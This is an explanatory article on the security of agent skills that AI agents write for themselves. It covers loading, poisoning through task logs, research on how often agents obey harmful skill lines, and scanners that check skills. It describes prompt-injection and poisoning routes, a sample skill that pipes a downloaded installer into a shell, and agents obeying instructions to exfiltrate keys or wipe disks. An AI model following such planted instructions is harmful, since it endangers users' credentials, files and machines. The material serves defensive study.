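# Security scanning and content-hash records for agent skills written by AI

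## What agent skills are and how agents come to write them

An agent skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with code, that an AI agent loads when it takes on a particular kind of task. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools such as a command shell, a file editor or a web browser, so that it can carry out work as well as answer questions. One skill might cover how to fill in PDF forms, and another how to put a new version of a website online. People wrote the first skills by hand, but some agents now write their own, based on work they have just finished or documents that a user points them to. A skill that an AI model wrote or edited is called a machine-authored skill, and that model is its author model.

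A skill remains available after the session that produced it. If the author model copied a dangerous command, or a hostile sentence from a web page, into the file, the agent will treat that text as guidance in every later session that loads the skill. Two safeguards address this risk. Security scanning examines a skill before an agent may use it, and a content hash, a short value computed from the skill's files, ties an approval to the exact version that someone examined.

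### The folder and how an agent loads it

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced the agent skills format in October 2025 and released it as an open standard that December. Its announcement, *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025), compares writing a skill to preparing an onboarding guide for a new hire. Several dozen products have since adopted the format, including Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Gemini CLI and OpenAI Codex (Li, Wu and colleagues, *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, 2026), and community marketplaces hold hundreds of thousands of skills.

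The Agent Skills *Specification*, which defines the standard, requires only one file, SKILL.md. The file opens with a header in YAML, a plain notation of field names and values. The header must include a name and a description. The name can have at most 64 characters (lowercase letters, digits and hyphens) and must match the folder's name. The description can have at most 1,024 characters and should cover what the skill does and when to use it. Optional fields hold a licence, system requirements, free-form metadata and a list of tools. The specification still marks the tools field, allowed-tools, as experimental.

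The body follows the header and is written in Markdown, which is ordinary text with light formatting marks. The specification recommends step-by-step instructions, examples and common edge cases, but it does not restrict what the body contains. By convention, a scripts folder holds code that the agent can run, a references folder holds documentation, and an assets folder holds templates, images and data. An author may add any other file, so a reviewer who opens only SKILL.md may miss most of the skill.

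Agents load all this in stages because a model can work with only a limited amount of text at once (its context window, measured in word fragments called tokens). At startup, the agent reads only the name and description of every installed skill, about 100 tokens each. When a task seems to match a description, the agent reads the whole SKILL.md body, which the specification recommends keeping under 5,000 tokens. Everything else stays on disk until the agent needs it for the task.

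Anthropic illustrates the sequence with a skill for PDF files. When the user's request arrives, the model has seen only the skill's description. It runs a shell command to read the skill's SKILL.md, follows a pointer there to a second file about forms, and can then run a bundled Python script that extracts the form's fields. Neither the script nor the PDF has to enter the context window. *Extend Claude with skills*, the manual page for Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, labels such a script "executed, not loaded".

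This saves a good deal of text but gives the agent only a partial view of the skill. The agent picks a skill based on its author's description, and the format has no check that the body matches it. When the agent runs a bundled script, it sees the output but not the code. The standard's design therefore lets an agent use a skill correctly without having read the code it runs.

### Instructions that run with the user's access

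An agent treats the body of a skill as instructions to follow, rather than as data to process like a spreadsheet it opens. Li and colleagues attribute this to how skills are loaded. The names and descriptions go into the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the conversation starts, and the agent treats the body as an extension of that prompt, with nothing to mark the text as untrusted.

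They contrast this with how databases handle a similar problem. A well-built program sends the database a command through one channel and the user's input through another, so the database cannot treat the input as part of the command. A skill has only one channel, so the author's instructions and any text the skill draws in while running reach the model as the same kind of natural language.

Prompt injection exploits that gap. The term covers any text placed in material an AI model reads so that the model follows it as an instruction, such as a line on a web page addressed to any agent that summarises the page. A defence for ordinary documents can at least start from the rule that they should not contain instructions for the model. A skill file consists of such instructions, so an injected line has the same form as the legitimate lines around it. Li and colleagues note that models differ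 in whether they obey such a line when it contradicts the user.

Scripts make skills riskier because they often run with the user's own privileges by default. On an unprotected machine, a script can read anything the user can, including passwords and access keys, and send it anywhere. The risk also depends on the software running the skill. The same SKILL.md runs in a sandbox (a closed-off environment) on Anthropic's programming interface, but has full access to the user's machine in Claude Code unless the user turns on the isolation modes it now offers. ChatGPT plugins, which OpenAI retired in 2024, were much more restricted. A plugin could perform only the operations in its published list, and its code ran on the provider's servers.

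### Instruction files and memory

Skills are one of several kinds of text that agents carry from session to session. Another is the instruction file, such as AGENTS.md or Claude Code's CLAUDE.md, which an agent reads as standing guidance. *Writing an effective AGENTS.md* (Kearns, 2026) describes how the file can give a coding agent the layout of a project, the commands to run, the files that need special handling and the conditions for calling a change complete. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, which maintains the format, agents automatically read the nearest AGENTS.md file. Anthropic says that a section of CLAUDE.md that has grown from a fact into a procedure belongs in a skill, whose body takes up almost no context until an agent uses it.

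Memory stores smaller things than skills do. Hermes Agent, made by the company Nous Research, keeps one file of up to 2,200 characters for notes about the environment and another of up to 1,375 characters for the user's preferences. It puts both into the system prompt at the start of every session. A sample entry in Nous Research's *Persistent Memory* records that the staging server, where a team tests a release before the public sees it, accepts connections on port 2222 instead of the usual 22.

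OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own machines and can reach through chat channels, sorts the three in much the same way. Its *Skill Workshop* assigns repeatable procedures to skills, facts about the user or the world to memory, and knowledge about one codebase to that project's documentation or AGENTS.md. These categories overlap in practice. Nous Research lists "techniques that worked" among the things memory may hold, and suggests putting a file location in a skill if a recurring task always needs it.

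### How agents produce skills

In its 2025 announcement, Anthropic said it hoped to eventually enable agents to create, edit and evaluate their own skills. Hermes Agent and OpenClaw now write skills by default, either during a task, in a review afterwards, or when the user asks.

The Hermes system prompt instructs the model, during a task, to save any non-trivial workflow for reuse. According to Nous Research's *Skills System*, this covers a multi-step procedure worth repeating, a working path found after errors and dead ends, and a correction from the user. The model saves the skill through a dedicated tool, which can also replace a passage in a skill, add or remove supporting files, or delete the whole folder. OpenClaw has a similar tool, and when a skill its agent wrote turns out to be wrong or incomplete, the agent corrects the misleading step in the same turn.

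The background review happens without any request, and OpenClaw's *Self-learning* describes how it works. OpenClaw queues a review after ten model iterations in a conversation, and the review normally starts once the agent has been idle for 30 seconds. The review is a copy of the conversation with one more instruction at the end. The copy still lists all the session's tools, but only the skill-writing tool works, so the review cannot repeat the task or send messages. It may make at most one change, and only with evidence that the user corrected how the agent worked, that the agent found a working approach only after several failed attempts, or that an existing skill contained a fault. It should leave out secrets, guesses, temporary failures and one-off tasks. Most reviews are expected to change nothing.

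Hermes runs a comparable review after a turn and may save a memory entry, a skill or both. The review has access to memory, the skill tool and read-only file tools. The user's main model runs it unless the operator assigns a cheaper one, which receives the recent turns in full but only a summary of the older ones. Nous Research reports that in its tests this captured nearly the same skills. Even so, the model that writes a skill may be one that the user never talked to, and it may know part of the work only from a summary.

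The third occasion for writing a skill is when a user runs the /learn command, which both products offer. In Hermes, the user can point it at a folder of code, a web documentation page, pasted notes, an entire book or the conversation so far (one sample request in Nous Research's manual is "how I just deployed the staging server"). The agent gathers the material with its ordinary tools and writes the skill to a house standard. For a large source, it writes a short SKILL.md with an index, plus one distilled file per chapter or topic. OpenClaw's version first looks at related skills and extends one if it already covers the task. With /learn, text written by strangers can end up in a skill, and some of them may have planted it on purpose.

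Agents also revise skills after writing them. Once a day, OpenClaw picks one of its agent's skills with a body over 12 kilobytes and has the model shorten it, moving whole sections into reference files. A second model call checks that no rule was lost. Claude Code can record how to build and launch a project as a skill, and it edits that file when a step fails. Hermes and OpenClaw apply their changes immediately by default, though each has a setting that holds at least the background changes for a person to review.

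### The deploy-staging example

OpenClaw uses the name deploy-staging for a sample skill in its documentation. An invented skill of that name will serve as the example from here on. Suppose a user asks an agent to put the current version of an application on the staging server. The deployment tool is missing, so the agent finds an installation command on the web, runs it, and completes the job. The user types /learn, and the agent writes a folder with two files. The first is SKILL.md:

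```
---
name: deploy-staging
description: Deploys the current branch to the staging
  server. Use when the user asks for a staging deployment.
allowed-tools: Bash
---

1. Run the tests. Stop if any test fails.
2. If the deployment tool is missing, download its
   installer and pipe it straight into the shell.
3. Run scripts/deploy.sh.
4. Check that the staging site responds. If it does not,
   restore the previous version.
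```

The second file, scripts/deploy.sh, builds the application, copies it to the staging server with the user's access key and restarts the service.

Most of this is sensible, and the model did not write it to cause harm. But the allowed-tools field in the header lists the shell (Bash) without limiting which commands it covers. Anthropic says that in Claude Code this field lets the agent use the listed tools without asking for permission during the turn that invokes the skill, and that it does not block any other tool. This entry therefore pre-approves every shell command, including those the task does not need, whereas an entry that named only git commands would pre-approve only those.

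Step 2 is worse because it passes the installer directly from the network into the shell. Neither the user nor the model sees the installer before it runs, and the server may send a different one next month. *Scan Before You Install* (Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues, 2026) gives this pattern as an example of a vulnerable skill, meaning one with a weakness its author did not intend. The paper reserves "malicious" for skills in which someone deliberately embedded the harm.

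### From draft to use

Activation is the moment when a skill becomes available for an agent to load and act on. The standard's documents use the word more narrowly, to mean when an agent reads the full SKILL.md into its context. The wider sense matters more for safety because once a skill is available, any matching request can trigger it.

Software can tie an approval to particular files by using a cryptographic hash function, which turns a sequence of bytes of any length into a value of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same bytes always give the same value. Changing a single character in deploy.sh would give a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same SHA-256 value as a given file. Comparing values shows whether the files have changed, but not whether they are safe.

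A controlled process for adding the deploy-staging skill has five steps: draft, scan, decision, record and load. The draft is held in quarantine, where people and scanners can inspect it but agents cannot load it. A scanner examines the files and reports each problem it detects. A person then decides whether to allow the skill, either directly or through a policy set in advance. The approval record stores that decision with the folder's content hash, and the approved skill is then activated. Each time an agent is about to load the skill, the agent's software computes the hash again and compares it with the recorded one.

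## How a generated skill becomes unsafe

Some skills become unsafe by mistake, when the model writing up ordinary work includes something it should have left out. Others become unsafe through an attack in which someone plants text in the material the model writes from. The finished file can look much the same in both cases.

### Mistakes without an attacker

Suppose the first staging deployment fails because the server rejects the access key. The agent prints the key, notices a missing character, and deploys successfully with the corrected key. The key is now in the session transcript. If the author model copies the whole working command, the key ends up in SKILL.md or deploy.sh, and then in every backup or shared repository that receives the folder. OpenClaw tells its reviewing model to leave secrets out, but the model might not follow that instruction.

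In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched a random sample of published skills from the marketplace SkillsMP for secrets and ran the suspicious ones in a sandbox with fake credentials. They classed 437 of the 520 skills that exposed credentials as negligent and 83 as malicious. Debugging output accounted for 1,007 of the 1,371 negligent faults. Agent software gives the model whatever a script prints, so a printed key enters the conversation, where the model can pick it up when it later writes a skill. Of the cases with a key written directly into the code, 72% showed signs of AI-assisted development. That does not prove that AI tools leak keys more often than people do, since AI tools now write so much code of every kind. The sample also did not cover the private skills that agents write for themselves.

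Another mistake is to turn a one-off fix into a standing rule. For example, a user might tell the agent to delete the old releases because the staging server's disk is full. This is sensible once, but if the author model adds "delete the old releases" as a regular step in deploy-staging, each deployment will delete the version that step 4 needs to restore when the site fails to respond.

A skill is useful only if it leaves out details specific to the original task, and the model writing it has to judge which details those are. In *Learning by Doing*, Chalef, Evans and colleagues (2026) describe a commercial service from Zep AI that compiles skills from agents' task logs, and they report where this judgment fails. A skill based on one successful attempt may include a step that depends on a value from that task alone. Merging similar procedures can also erase a difference between them. In one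 test scenario, one variant of a task concerned items that were "liked and downloaded" and another, items that were "liked or downloaded". The compiler kept a single rule for both, and in two configurations the agents did worse with the skill than without it.

Skills can acquire unnecessary access in the same way. An agent may use an administrator key once because the ordinary key has expired, and the skill may then use that key every time. The transcript shows that the command worked but not whether a weaker key or a narrower list of tools would have been enough, so the author model has little to prompt it to reduce the access.

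### How data turns into an instruction

In the second route, the harmful line comes from outside. *SkillJack* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) divides the making and use of a skill into four stages: load, transform, persist and route. To see what happens at each stage, suppose that in the deploy-staging example, the web page with the installation command also contains a line, planted by a stranger, that tells the agent to send a configuration file to an outside address.

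1. **Load.** The user types /learn, and the agent gathers the session transcript, including the text of the page. The planted line is still data. It sits inside a tool result, next to the address of the page, and a careful model has grounds to distrust it.
2. **Transform.** The author model condenses the transcript into a procedure. It drops the page address, the error messages and the false starts, and it writes what remains as numbered steps in its own words. If the planted line survives, it is now one step among several, in the same voice as the rest.
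3. **Persist.** The agent saves the folder to its skill library, which is separate from the transcript. Deleting the transcript does not delete the skill.
4. **Route.** Weeks later, someone asks for a staging deployment. The agent matches the request to the skill's description, loads the body and follows it. The web page plays no part any more and may not even exist.

In the second stage, the line loses the marks that show where it came from, which changes how it is treated. The attacker doesn't need access to the skill folder, because the agent writes the file with its own permissions. The same attack can work through a shared task log. If a system learns from the sessions of many users, any one of them can contribute a hostile record.

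Many planted lines never reach the finished skill. In *When Experience Becomes Instruction*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) name three conditions for a planted line to succeed: the hostile record has to reach the author model, the model has to accept the behaviour as a reusable lesson, and the behaviour has to survive the rewriting. They consider the second the main bottleneck, because a model looking for lessons has good reason to ignore an isolated event.

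### Measured success of poisoning through experience

Two groups published experiments on this route in August 2026. In SkillJack, the attacker could get a record into the pool that the agent learns from, but could not edit the skill library, change the code that extracts skills, or control which skill the agent picks later. Ying and colleagues, at Tencent's Zhuque Lab, tested two systems that turn experience into skills, SkillX and Anything2Skill, both running on the DeepSeek-v4-flash model. Of the 150 records they supplied, 65 contained a harmful action presented as ordinary work, 65 had openly malicious wording, and 20 were clean.

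SkillX produced skills from essentially every record. A language model acting as a safety judge flagged 98.5% of the 65 disguised records, but only 11.4% of the 264 skills that SkillX made from them. When Anything2Skill read the records as documents, it made skills from 41.5% of the disguised ones and none of the openly malicious ones. The judge's flag rate fell here too, from 100% of the disguised records to 44.4% of the resulting skills. Scanning the transcript therefore cannot replace scanning the skill. The transcript can also contain warning signs that are missing from the finished file, so a reviewer who still has the transcript should read both.

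Ying and colleagues then measured how often each system chose a harmful skill for later requests. SkillX did so on 56.2% of 32 tasks that matched the attack and 20% of 15 unrelated tasks, and Anything2Skill did so on 89.2% of 65 matching tasks. These rates probably overstate the danger to an ordinary library, since poisoned skills made up 305 of the 356 skills in the SkillX library and all 30 in the Anything2Skill library. The rates also measure only selection, as no agent carried out the harm. A task counted if the chosen skill matched a list of risky patterns or the judge considered it a violation. In a small extra check, the model wrote code with dangerous calls on three of four poisoned tasks and on neither of two clean ones.

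The cleanup test used 25 tasks. The attack triggered on 68% of them when the poisoned records were directly in the model's context, and on 40% when the skills were there instead. After the researchers deleted the source records but kept the skills, it triggered on 32%, a drop from ten tasks to eight. The attack was less likely to trigger on a given task when it came through a skill, but deleting the records barely weakened it.

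Chen, Jiang and colleagues gave their attacker a similar position: an ordinary user who contributes sessions to a shared pool and can read the existing skill but not other users' records. Their main target was SkillClaw, which builds skills from many users' sessions. Each batch held 30 records, three of them hostile. They tested four harms, using harmless stand-ins for the real targets: leaking credentials, deleting source data, changing where software packages come from, and turning off security checks. Across six models used to write a spreadsheet skill, the harmful behaviour entered the skill in 546 of 600 trials (91.0%). The results ranged from 70 of 100 trials for GPT-5.4 to all 100 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and one of the Qwen models.

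The attack succeeded far more often when hostile records were repeated. With one hostile record among 30, it succeeded in 5 of 25 trials; with two, it succeeded in 21, and with three, in all 25. Learning only from repeated experience is a sensible defence against accidents, but a patient attacker can supply the repetition.

With the same proportion of hostile records, attacks on a second system, Trace2Skill, succeeded in 369 of 600 trials (61.5%). Trace2Skill separates successes from failures and analyses each record before merging the lessons. Instructions to delete source data entered the skill file in 124 of 150 trials, but instructions to weaken security checks did so in only 28 of 150. Chen, Jiang and colleagues counted a trial as a success when the behaviour appeared in the skill file, and did not measure whether an agent would later act on it. They also ran no cleanup test and left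 SkillClaw's optional quality checks off. Those checks cover the quality of a session and whether a skill works, but not whether the contributor is trustworthy.

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) later reported far lower success rates in *SkillPoison*, where they ran both August attacks nine times each against Trace2Skill and a third system, AutoSkill. Of the 36 attempts, the systems rejected 24, kept part of the behaviour in 9 and kept all of it in 3. The attack that had worked in 61.5% of trials on Trace2Skill failed in all nine. Nine attempts are few, and the group used the retest to motivate its own rival method, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large. Another experiment on AutoSkill, *EvoSkill Injection* (2026), got harmful capabilities into stored skills in 43.5% to 54.6% of cases when the attacker had up to four tries. Success evidently depends heavily on the set-up,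 so the 91% figure is good evidence that the attack can work but not a reliable guide to how often it would work elsewhere.

The rival method, SkillPoison, uses only records of tasks that succeeded through behaviour that was right for the task. The attacker influences which successes the author model learns from and adds notes about why they succeeded. The model then writes a rule that is too broad, and later agents apply it where it does harm. Zhang and colleagues report a 95.71% success rate for the attack. The mistake is the same as in the deleted releases, but here the attacker causes it deliberately. Searching the individual records for malicious content does not reveal the attack because they contain none.

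### Whether agents obey a harmful skill

A harmful line in a skill matters only if an agent loads the skill and follows that line. In *SKILL-INJECT*, Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (February 2026) tested whether agents follow such lines. They placed harmful text in 23 skills and combined it with ordinary tasks to make 202 test pairs. They ran these on Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI with the models of the time.

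Most of the pairs contained instructions whose harm depends on context. For example, sending a copy of each edited document to a central server is good practice if the company approves the server, but theft if a stranger owns it. Without a policy on such instructions, agents followed them between 41% of the time (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 79% of the time (Gemini 3 Flash). Schmotz and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that complies without such a policy has not clearly done wrong, so they also ran the tests with an explicit warning in the system prompt. The warning generally lowered the rates, but not to zero.

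Other instructions were harmful in any setting, such as wiping a disk or encrypting the user's files for ransom. In single runs, agents obeyed these instructions between 8.5% (Haiku 4.5) and 68.3% (GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini) of the time. Newer models have replaced all the ones tested, and the exact rates have probably changed, but an injected line in a skill still looks like the legitimate instructions around it.

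Payloads in scripts succeeded more often than payloads in the text. Agents carried out 71.8% of the context-dependent harms placed in a separate script and 53.8% of those written in SKILL.md. They often ran the script without checking it. An AI-written skill with a deploy.sh carries this risk even if the same model wrote it and runs it, because a new session starts without the context in which the file was written.

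*Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao et al., 2026) followed skills from the task that produced them to a later session. The researchers ran Claude Code, Codex, Hermes and OpenClaw, all on the model MiniMax-M2.7, with several skill-writing methods, including Hermes's own. Each of 25 episodes had 18 learning tasks, half of them malicious. The researchers then cleared everything except the skill library and gave the agent three harmless tasks in a new session. All 21 combinations of agent and method wrote unsafe skills. In 19 of them the agent later retrieved an unsafe skill, and in 15 it went on to cause harm.

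Results varied widely by method. EvoSkill led to harm in 25% to 31% of new-session tasks, depending on the agent, while SkillOpt wrote unsafe skills but never led to harm in a new session. Across all combinations of method and agent, an average of 13.1% of new-session tasks ended in harm. When Mao and colleagues replaced the malicious learning tasks with harmless ones, the average fell to 1.5%. This is the best available hint about the effect of a model's own mistakes, and it suggests that they rarely lead to serious harm of the kinds in this benchmark. The benchmark would mostly not have counted more common mistakes, such as a leaked key or an overly broad rule about old releases.

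### Why persistence matters

An ordinary prompt injection, such as hostile text on a web page, has no further effect after the user closes the session unless the agent opens the page again. If the text has been saved in a skill, the agent reads it again whenever the user makes a request that uses the skill.

In one of Mao and colleagues' examples, a skill causes harm many tasks after the agent saves it. A user asks for a Git hook, a small script that runs automatically at certain points in a project's history, to send local settings files to a team address. The agent saves the hook in a skill as the standard convention. Later, in a new session, a user asks only for the standard hooks for a new copy of a project. The agent follows the skill and writes a hook that sends the new copy's private settings to the same outside address. Without the skill, the same request is harmless. Nothing in the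 second conversation would alert the user, and searching it for hostile text would find nothing.

In the same experiments, mixing harmless tasks into the updates did not remove the unsafe step, because the agent revised the useful parts around it. A poisoned skill can also seem useful. When Chen, Jiang and colleagues gave an agent 100 normal spreadsheet tasks, it completed 20% of them with a poisoned skill and 18% with no skill, so a user might reasonably conclude that the skill was good.

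Agents that follow a bad skill also produce new records containing the same behaviour, and the AI writing the next round of skills may treat those records as independent confirmation of the skill. Chen, Jiang and colleagues raise this possibility but did not test it, because their experiments stopped after one round.

Li and colleagues point to two further effects. In effect, a user who approves a skill once approves it for all later sessions, including actions not listed in its description. A skill that can write files can also edit AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, and those edits affect sessions in which the agent never loads the skill and remain after the user removes its folder.

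### Safeguards for skills compiled from task logs

The design of Zep AI's service exposes it to all of these risks, because it learns from logs full of text that outsiders may control and can put a skill into use without human involvement. *Learning by Doing*, published in November 2026, lists five threats and how the service addresses each.

| Threat | How it arises | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked details | A skill copies a name, identifier, credential or private web address from a log | A model replaces such values with placeholders, and scanners reject skills that still contain them |
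| Injected instructions | The compiling model keeps an instruction from tool output or user text | The models treat log text as data, and scanners reject instructions that come from tool output |
| False or poisoned outcomes | A failed or harmful run passes for a success | Only successes that a tool, an authorised person or an outside system has confirmed can support a new skill |
| Flow across boundaries | Evidence from one organisation enters a skill that another reads | Each skill draws on one agent's logs, restricted documents stay out, and sharing needs a person's approval |
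| Unsafe procedures | A skill directs the agent to change data, send messages or move money | The operator can require a person's approval for skills that use chosen tools |

Several of these safeguards rely on a rule that each claim in a skill must cite the logged events that support it. One model proposes the skill, ordinary code checks that the cited events exist, and a second model judges whether they support the claim. A reviewer can use the citations to see where each step came from. Agents receive a copy of the skill without the citations.

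The service also uses the citations for cleanup. When a person deletes a log, the service immediately withdraws every skill that cites it and then schedules a repair. This addresses the weakness in SkillJack's cleanup test, where skills survived the deletion of their sources. However, a step that drew on the deleted log without citing it would stay in use.

It is not known how well the safeguards resist an attacker. Chalef and colleagues measured whether skills help agents finish tasks, but did not attack the service. Skills raised pass rates by 4.5 to 18.8 percentage points on the three main benchmarks. The requirement for confirmed success should stop someone who fakes a good outcome, but it looks weaker against SkillPoison, whose records all describe real, verified successes. The service can verify who confirmed an outcome, but not whether the confirmation is true or the lesson applies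 elsewhere.

Mao and colleagues tested a defence against attack called SafeEvolve. It checks a skill when the agent writes it, deletes or narrows unsafe passages, and tracks harm when agents reuse the skill. On OpenClaw, it cut harm in new sessions from 21.3% of tasks to 4.0%, but the share of harmless tasks that agents finished also fell, from 53.3% to 40.7%. A gentler version recovered most of that loss, and harm rose only to 5.3%.

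### No publisher, no reputation, no upstream copy

Someone who downloads a skill can look at who published it, how many people use it and what they say about it. Li and colleagues give reasons to discount these signals. No marketplace ties publication to a verified identity, attackers can inflate download counts and ratings, and a publisher can change a skill after people have installed it. Other people's use of the same skill still has some value. When Chen, Zhang and colleagues reported the 83 malicious skills in their sample, SkillsMP removed all of them. A user can also compare the local files with the upstream copy in the publisher's repository to see which lines differ.

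A skill that an agent wrote for itself may exist on only one machine, so no other user can find a fault first and report it. No marketplace can withdraw the skill. There may be no clean earlier version to compare it with, because the first version may already contain the fault.

Checking the author does not help much either. A check of the skill's origin will correctly confirm that it came from the user's own agent, even if the agent was working from hostile material. Chen, Jiang and colleagues write that "authentic provenance is not trustworthy provenance". They tried a different check, which accepts a lesson only when at least three users in three separate groups support it. In a pilot test, it blocked all 25 poisoned skills and let through the one legitimate example they tried. Lessons that an agent learns from a single user's sessions could never pass this check, even if they were sound.

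A self-written skill does have a history on the same machine. The session transcript records the web pages, errors and user corrections that led to the skill. If the software has kept the transcript and linked the skill to it, a reviewer can trace a suspicious step back to its source. The user may also remember the session, though a background review can write a skill without the user noticing. Without the transcript, the reviewer can judge only the files in the skill's folder.

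## Scanning text and code with fixed rules

A rule-based scanner checks the files in a skill against a fixed list of warning signs, such as a command that deletes a home folder or a string in the format of an access key. It records each match as a finding. The scanner reads the files but never runs them, which is called static analysis.

OpenClaw's *Skill workshop plugin*, a manual page from May 2026, describes a scanner with seven rules for skills written by OpenClaw's own agent. Hermes' *Skills Guard* has about 120 rules, which Nous Research wrote mainly for skills that users download. Its code is in the NousResearch/hermes-agent repository on GitHub, listed in Nous Research's *Contributing to Hermes Agent*, and the details below date from July 2026. NVIDIA's *SkillSpector* is a free stand-alone scanner. NVIDIA listed 64 patterns for it in May 2026 and 68 by July.

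### Files and folder structure

The scan starts by listing every file in the folder, including any that SKILL.md doesn't mention. Hermes sets limits of 50 files, one megabyte in total and 256 kilobytes per file. OpenClaw caps each generated file at 40,000 bytes by default and accepts supporting files only in four named subfolders. A large skill is unusual, and a person is unlikely to read all of it, though size alone is not harmful.

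The scanner then looks for files it cannot read as text. Hermes keeps a list of file types that do not belong in a skill, such as installers and compiled programs. In August 2026, NVIDIA's *SkillSpector v2.9.4* (2026) added a check that reports a high-severity finding when a skill contains Python bytecode, the compiled form of a Python script. Bytecode can differ from the readable script beside it, so someone who reviews the script may not see the code that runs.

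Scanners need a separate check for symbolic links, which are folder entries that point to files elsewhere. If a link leads outside the skill, the scanner may read an unrelated private file, or approve content that can later change while the folder stays the same. SkillSpector 2.9.4 rejects all linked content. The deploy-staging skill has two small text files and no links, so it passes all these checks.

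### Text patterns

Most rules that scan text are regular expressions, which are patterns that can each match many different strings. One Hermes rule matches the download command curl followed, on the same line, by a vertical bar (which passes the output to another program) and the name of a shell. Any web address can appear between curl and the bar. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) defines such a rule as a regular expression with a severity and a class of attack.

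Hermes sorts its rules into twelve categories. They cover sending data out, destroying data, opening network connections, running other programs, reaching into other folders, gaining extra privileges, mining cryptocurrency, prompt injection, disguised code, exposed credentials, risky software downloads, and persistence (changes that remain after the task ends). OpenClaw's seven rules cover far less. The table lists these seven beside the nearest rules in the other two scanners.

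| What the skill contains | OpenClaw | Hermes | SkillSpector |
|---|---|---|---|
| An order to ignore earlier instructions | Blocks | Critical | High |
| References to system prompts or hidden instructions | Blocks | High or critical | Medium or high |
| Encouragement to bypass tool approval | Blocks | No direct equivalent | High |
| A download piped into a shell | Blocks | Critical | High |
| Secrets from the environment sent over the network | Blocks | Critical | Critical |
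| Broad recursive deletion | Warns | Critical for the root or home folder | No named pattern |
| Permission for anyone to change a file | Warns | Medium | No named pattern |

The scanners use different severity scales. Hermes rates deleting a home folder as critical, but OpenClaw rates it as only a warning, so a severity rating means little without the name of the scanner that assigned it.

Step 2 of deploy-staging should trigger the rule about piped downloads but doesn't, because the author model described the action in a sentence ("download its installer and pipe it straight into the shell") instead of writing out the command. The Hermes pattern matches only the literal command, and OpenClaw's rule also looks for curl or wget. An agent that follows the sentence will write the command itself and run it.

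Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, examined 1,935 cases in which four rule-only scanners let a malicious skill through. In 482 cases, the skill expressed the harmful step in ordinary language. In another 1,120, the scanner had no rule for the behaviour, or its rule did not match.

Chen and Ji (2026), in *SkillsMetric*, tested their own static scanner on 2,266 skills and found a similar pattern. It detected 93% of attacks that sent data out, but only 42% of prompt injections written in natural language. It detected none of the attacks that wrecked the host machine with common shell commands. Legitimate maintenance uses many of the same commands, so a strict rule against them would also flag legitimate skills.

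Adding rules helps only up to a point. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) gathered 115,209 rules from two general-purpose collections and kept 58,674 after removing duplicates and unusable ones. Even with that many rules, it treats a match as supporting evidence and leaves the verdict to a later stage of analysis.

### Invisible characters and hidden comments

A SKILL.md file can contain text that an agent can read but a person can't see, because Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes characters that take up no space on the screen. NVIDIA's *Tier 1*, part of the manual for a broader checking tool called SkillEvaluator, ranks these characters by how suspicious they are.

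The tool rates tag characters as critical because they can spell out an entire invisible message, which it decodes for the reviewer. It rates text-direction controls as high because they can make a line of code display in a different order from the one in the file. Zero-width characters are rated only medium or low because they have ordinary uses in Persian spelling and combined emoji, but a long run of them raises the severity.

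HTML comments can also hide text. Markdown viewers usually don't display them, but an agent reads the raw file. Hermes flags a comment that contains a word such as "ignore", "secret" or "system", so it would also flag a harmless note about system requirements. SkillSpector 2.9.4 added a check for long stretches of blank space that push an instruction out of view.

Invisible characters can also stop an ordinary text pattern from matching. Gandhi and colleagues' scanner therefore converts equivalent characters to a single form and removes unnecessary ones before applying some of its rules. It keeps a map back to the original text so it can still report the correct location of a finding in the file.

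### Secrets

If the author model copied the corrected access key from the failed staging deployment into deploy.sh, a rule for detecting secrets might catch it, because many keys have a recognisable format. AWS key identifiers start with the same four letters, followed by 16 more characters, and a private key file usually has a standard opening line. For keys without a known format, Hermes looks for a word such as "token" or "password" next to a quoted string of at least 20 characters. A short server password in the middle of a sentence matches neither kind of rule.

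Skills often contain sample values that only look like secrets, so SkillEvaluator ignores common placeholders such as YOUR_API_KEY_HERE. It also searches for email addresses, phone numbers and file paths that include a person's name, all of which an author model can easily copy from a session. The tool needs the submitter's name to recognise a personal path. Without it, the tool skips that check and logs the omission.

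### Reading code as a tree

A text pattern for the word "exec" matches it whether or not it runs code. In Python, exec runs a string as a program, while a JavaScript method with the same name only searches text. One of SkillSpector's analyses raised false alarms by treating the two as the same, until NVIDIA's *SkillSpector v2.5.3* (2026) fixed the problem.

Syntax-tree analysis avoids many of these mistakes. A parser turns the program into a tree of its grammatical parts, in which each function call is a node with the function's name and inputs below it. The scanner can then search for calls to exec without flagging comments or documentation that mention it, because those don't produce call nodes.

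SkillSpector has nine tree rules, all for Python. It rates two things as critical: a direct call to exec, and running code that came from the network or from encoded data. It rates a call that starts another program as high. None of these rules applies to deploy.sh, which is a shell script, so SkillSpector has to check that file as text.

Ordinary code scanners have used fixed rules for years, but they were not built to read instructions for an agent. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu et al., 2026), the study behind SkillSpector, tested three of these scanners (Bandit, Semgrep and Snyk Code) on 100 skills, half of them vulnerable. The tools found between 58% and 68% of the vulnerable skills and none of the prompt-injection patterns.

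### Following data to the network

Reading a key is normal, and so is contacting a server. The combination matters more, particularly if the key is what the program sends. Taint tracking follows data through a program to find out. Take these three lines of Python:

```
key = os.environ["STAGING_KEY"]
headers = {"Authorization": key}
requests.post(server, headers=headers)
```

The first line reads a secret from the environment, the set of values that the operating system passes to a program. A taint tracker treats this read as a source and marks the variable "key" as tainted. The second line builds "headers" from "key", so the tracker marks "headers" too. The third line sends "headers" over the network, so the tracker treats that line as a sink, a place where tainted data should not arrive unchecked. The tracker then reports the whole path from source to sink.

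SkillSpector rates a data path as critical if it carries a credential to the network, or if it carries text from the network or the user into a command that runs. Coverage also depends on the language here. According to Yang and colleagues, Cisco's skill-scanner follows data through both Python and shell code, so it could in principle trace the access key in deploy.sh.

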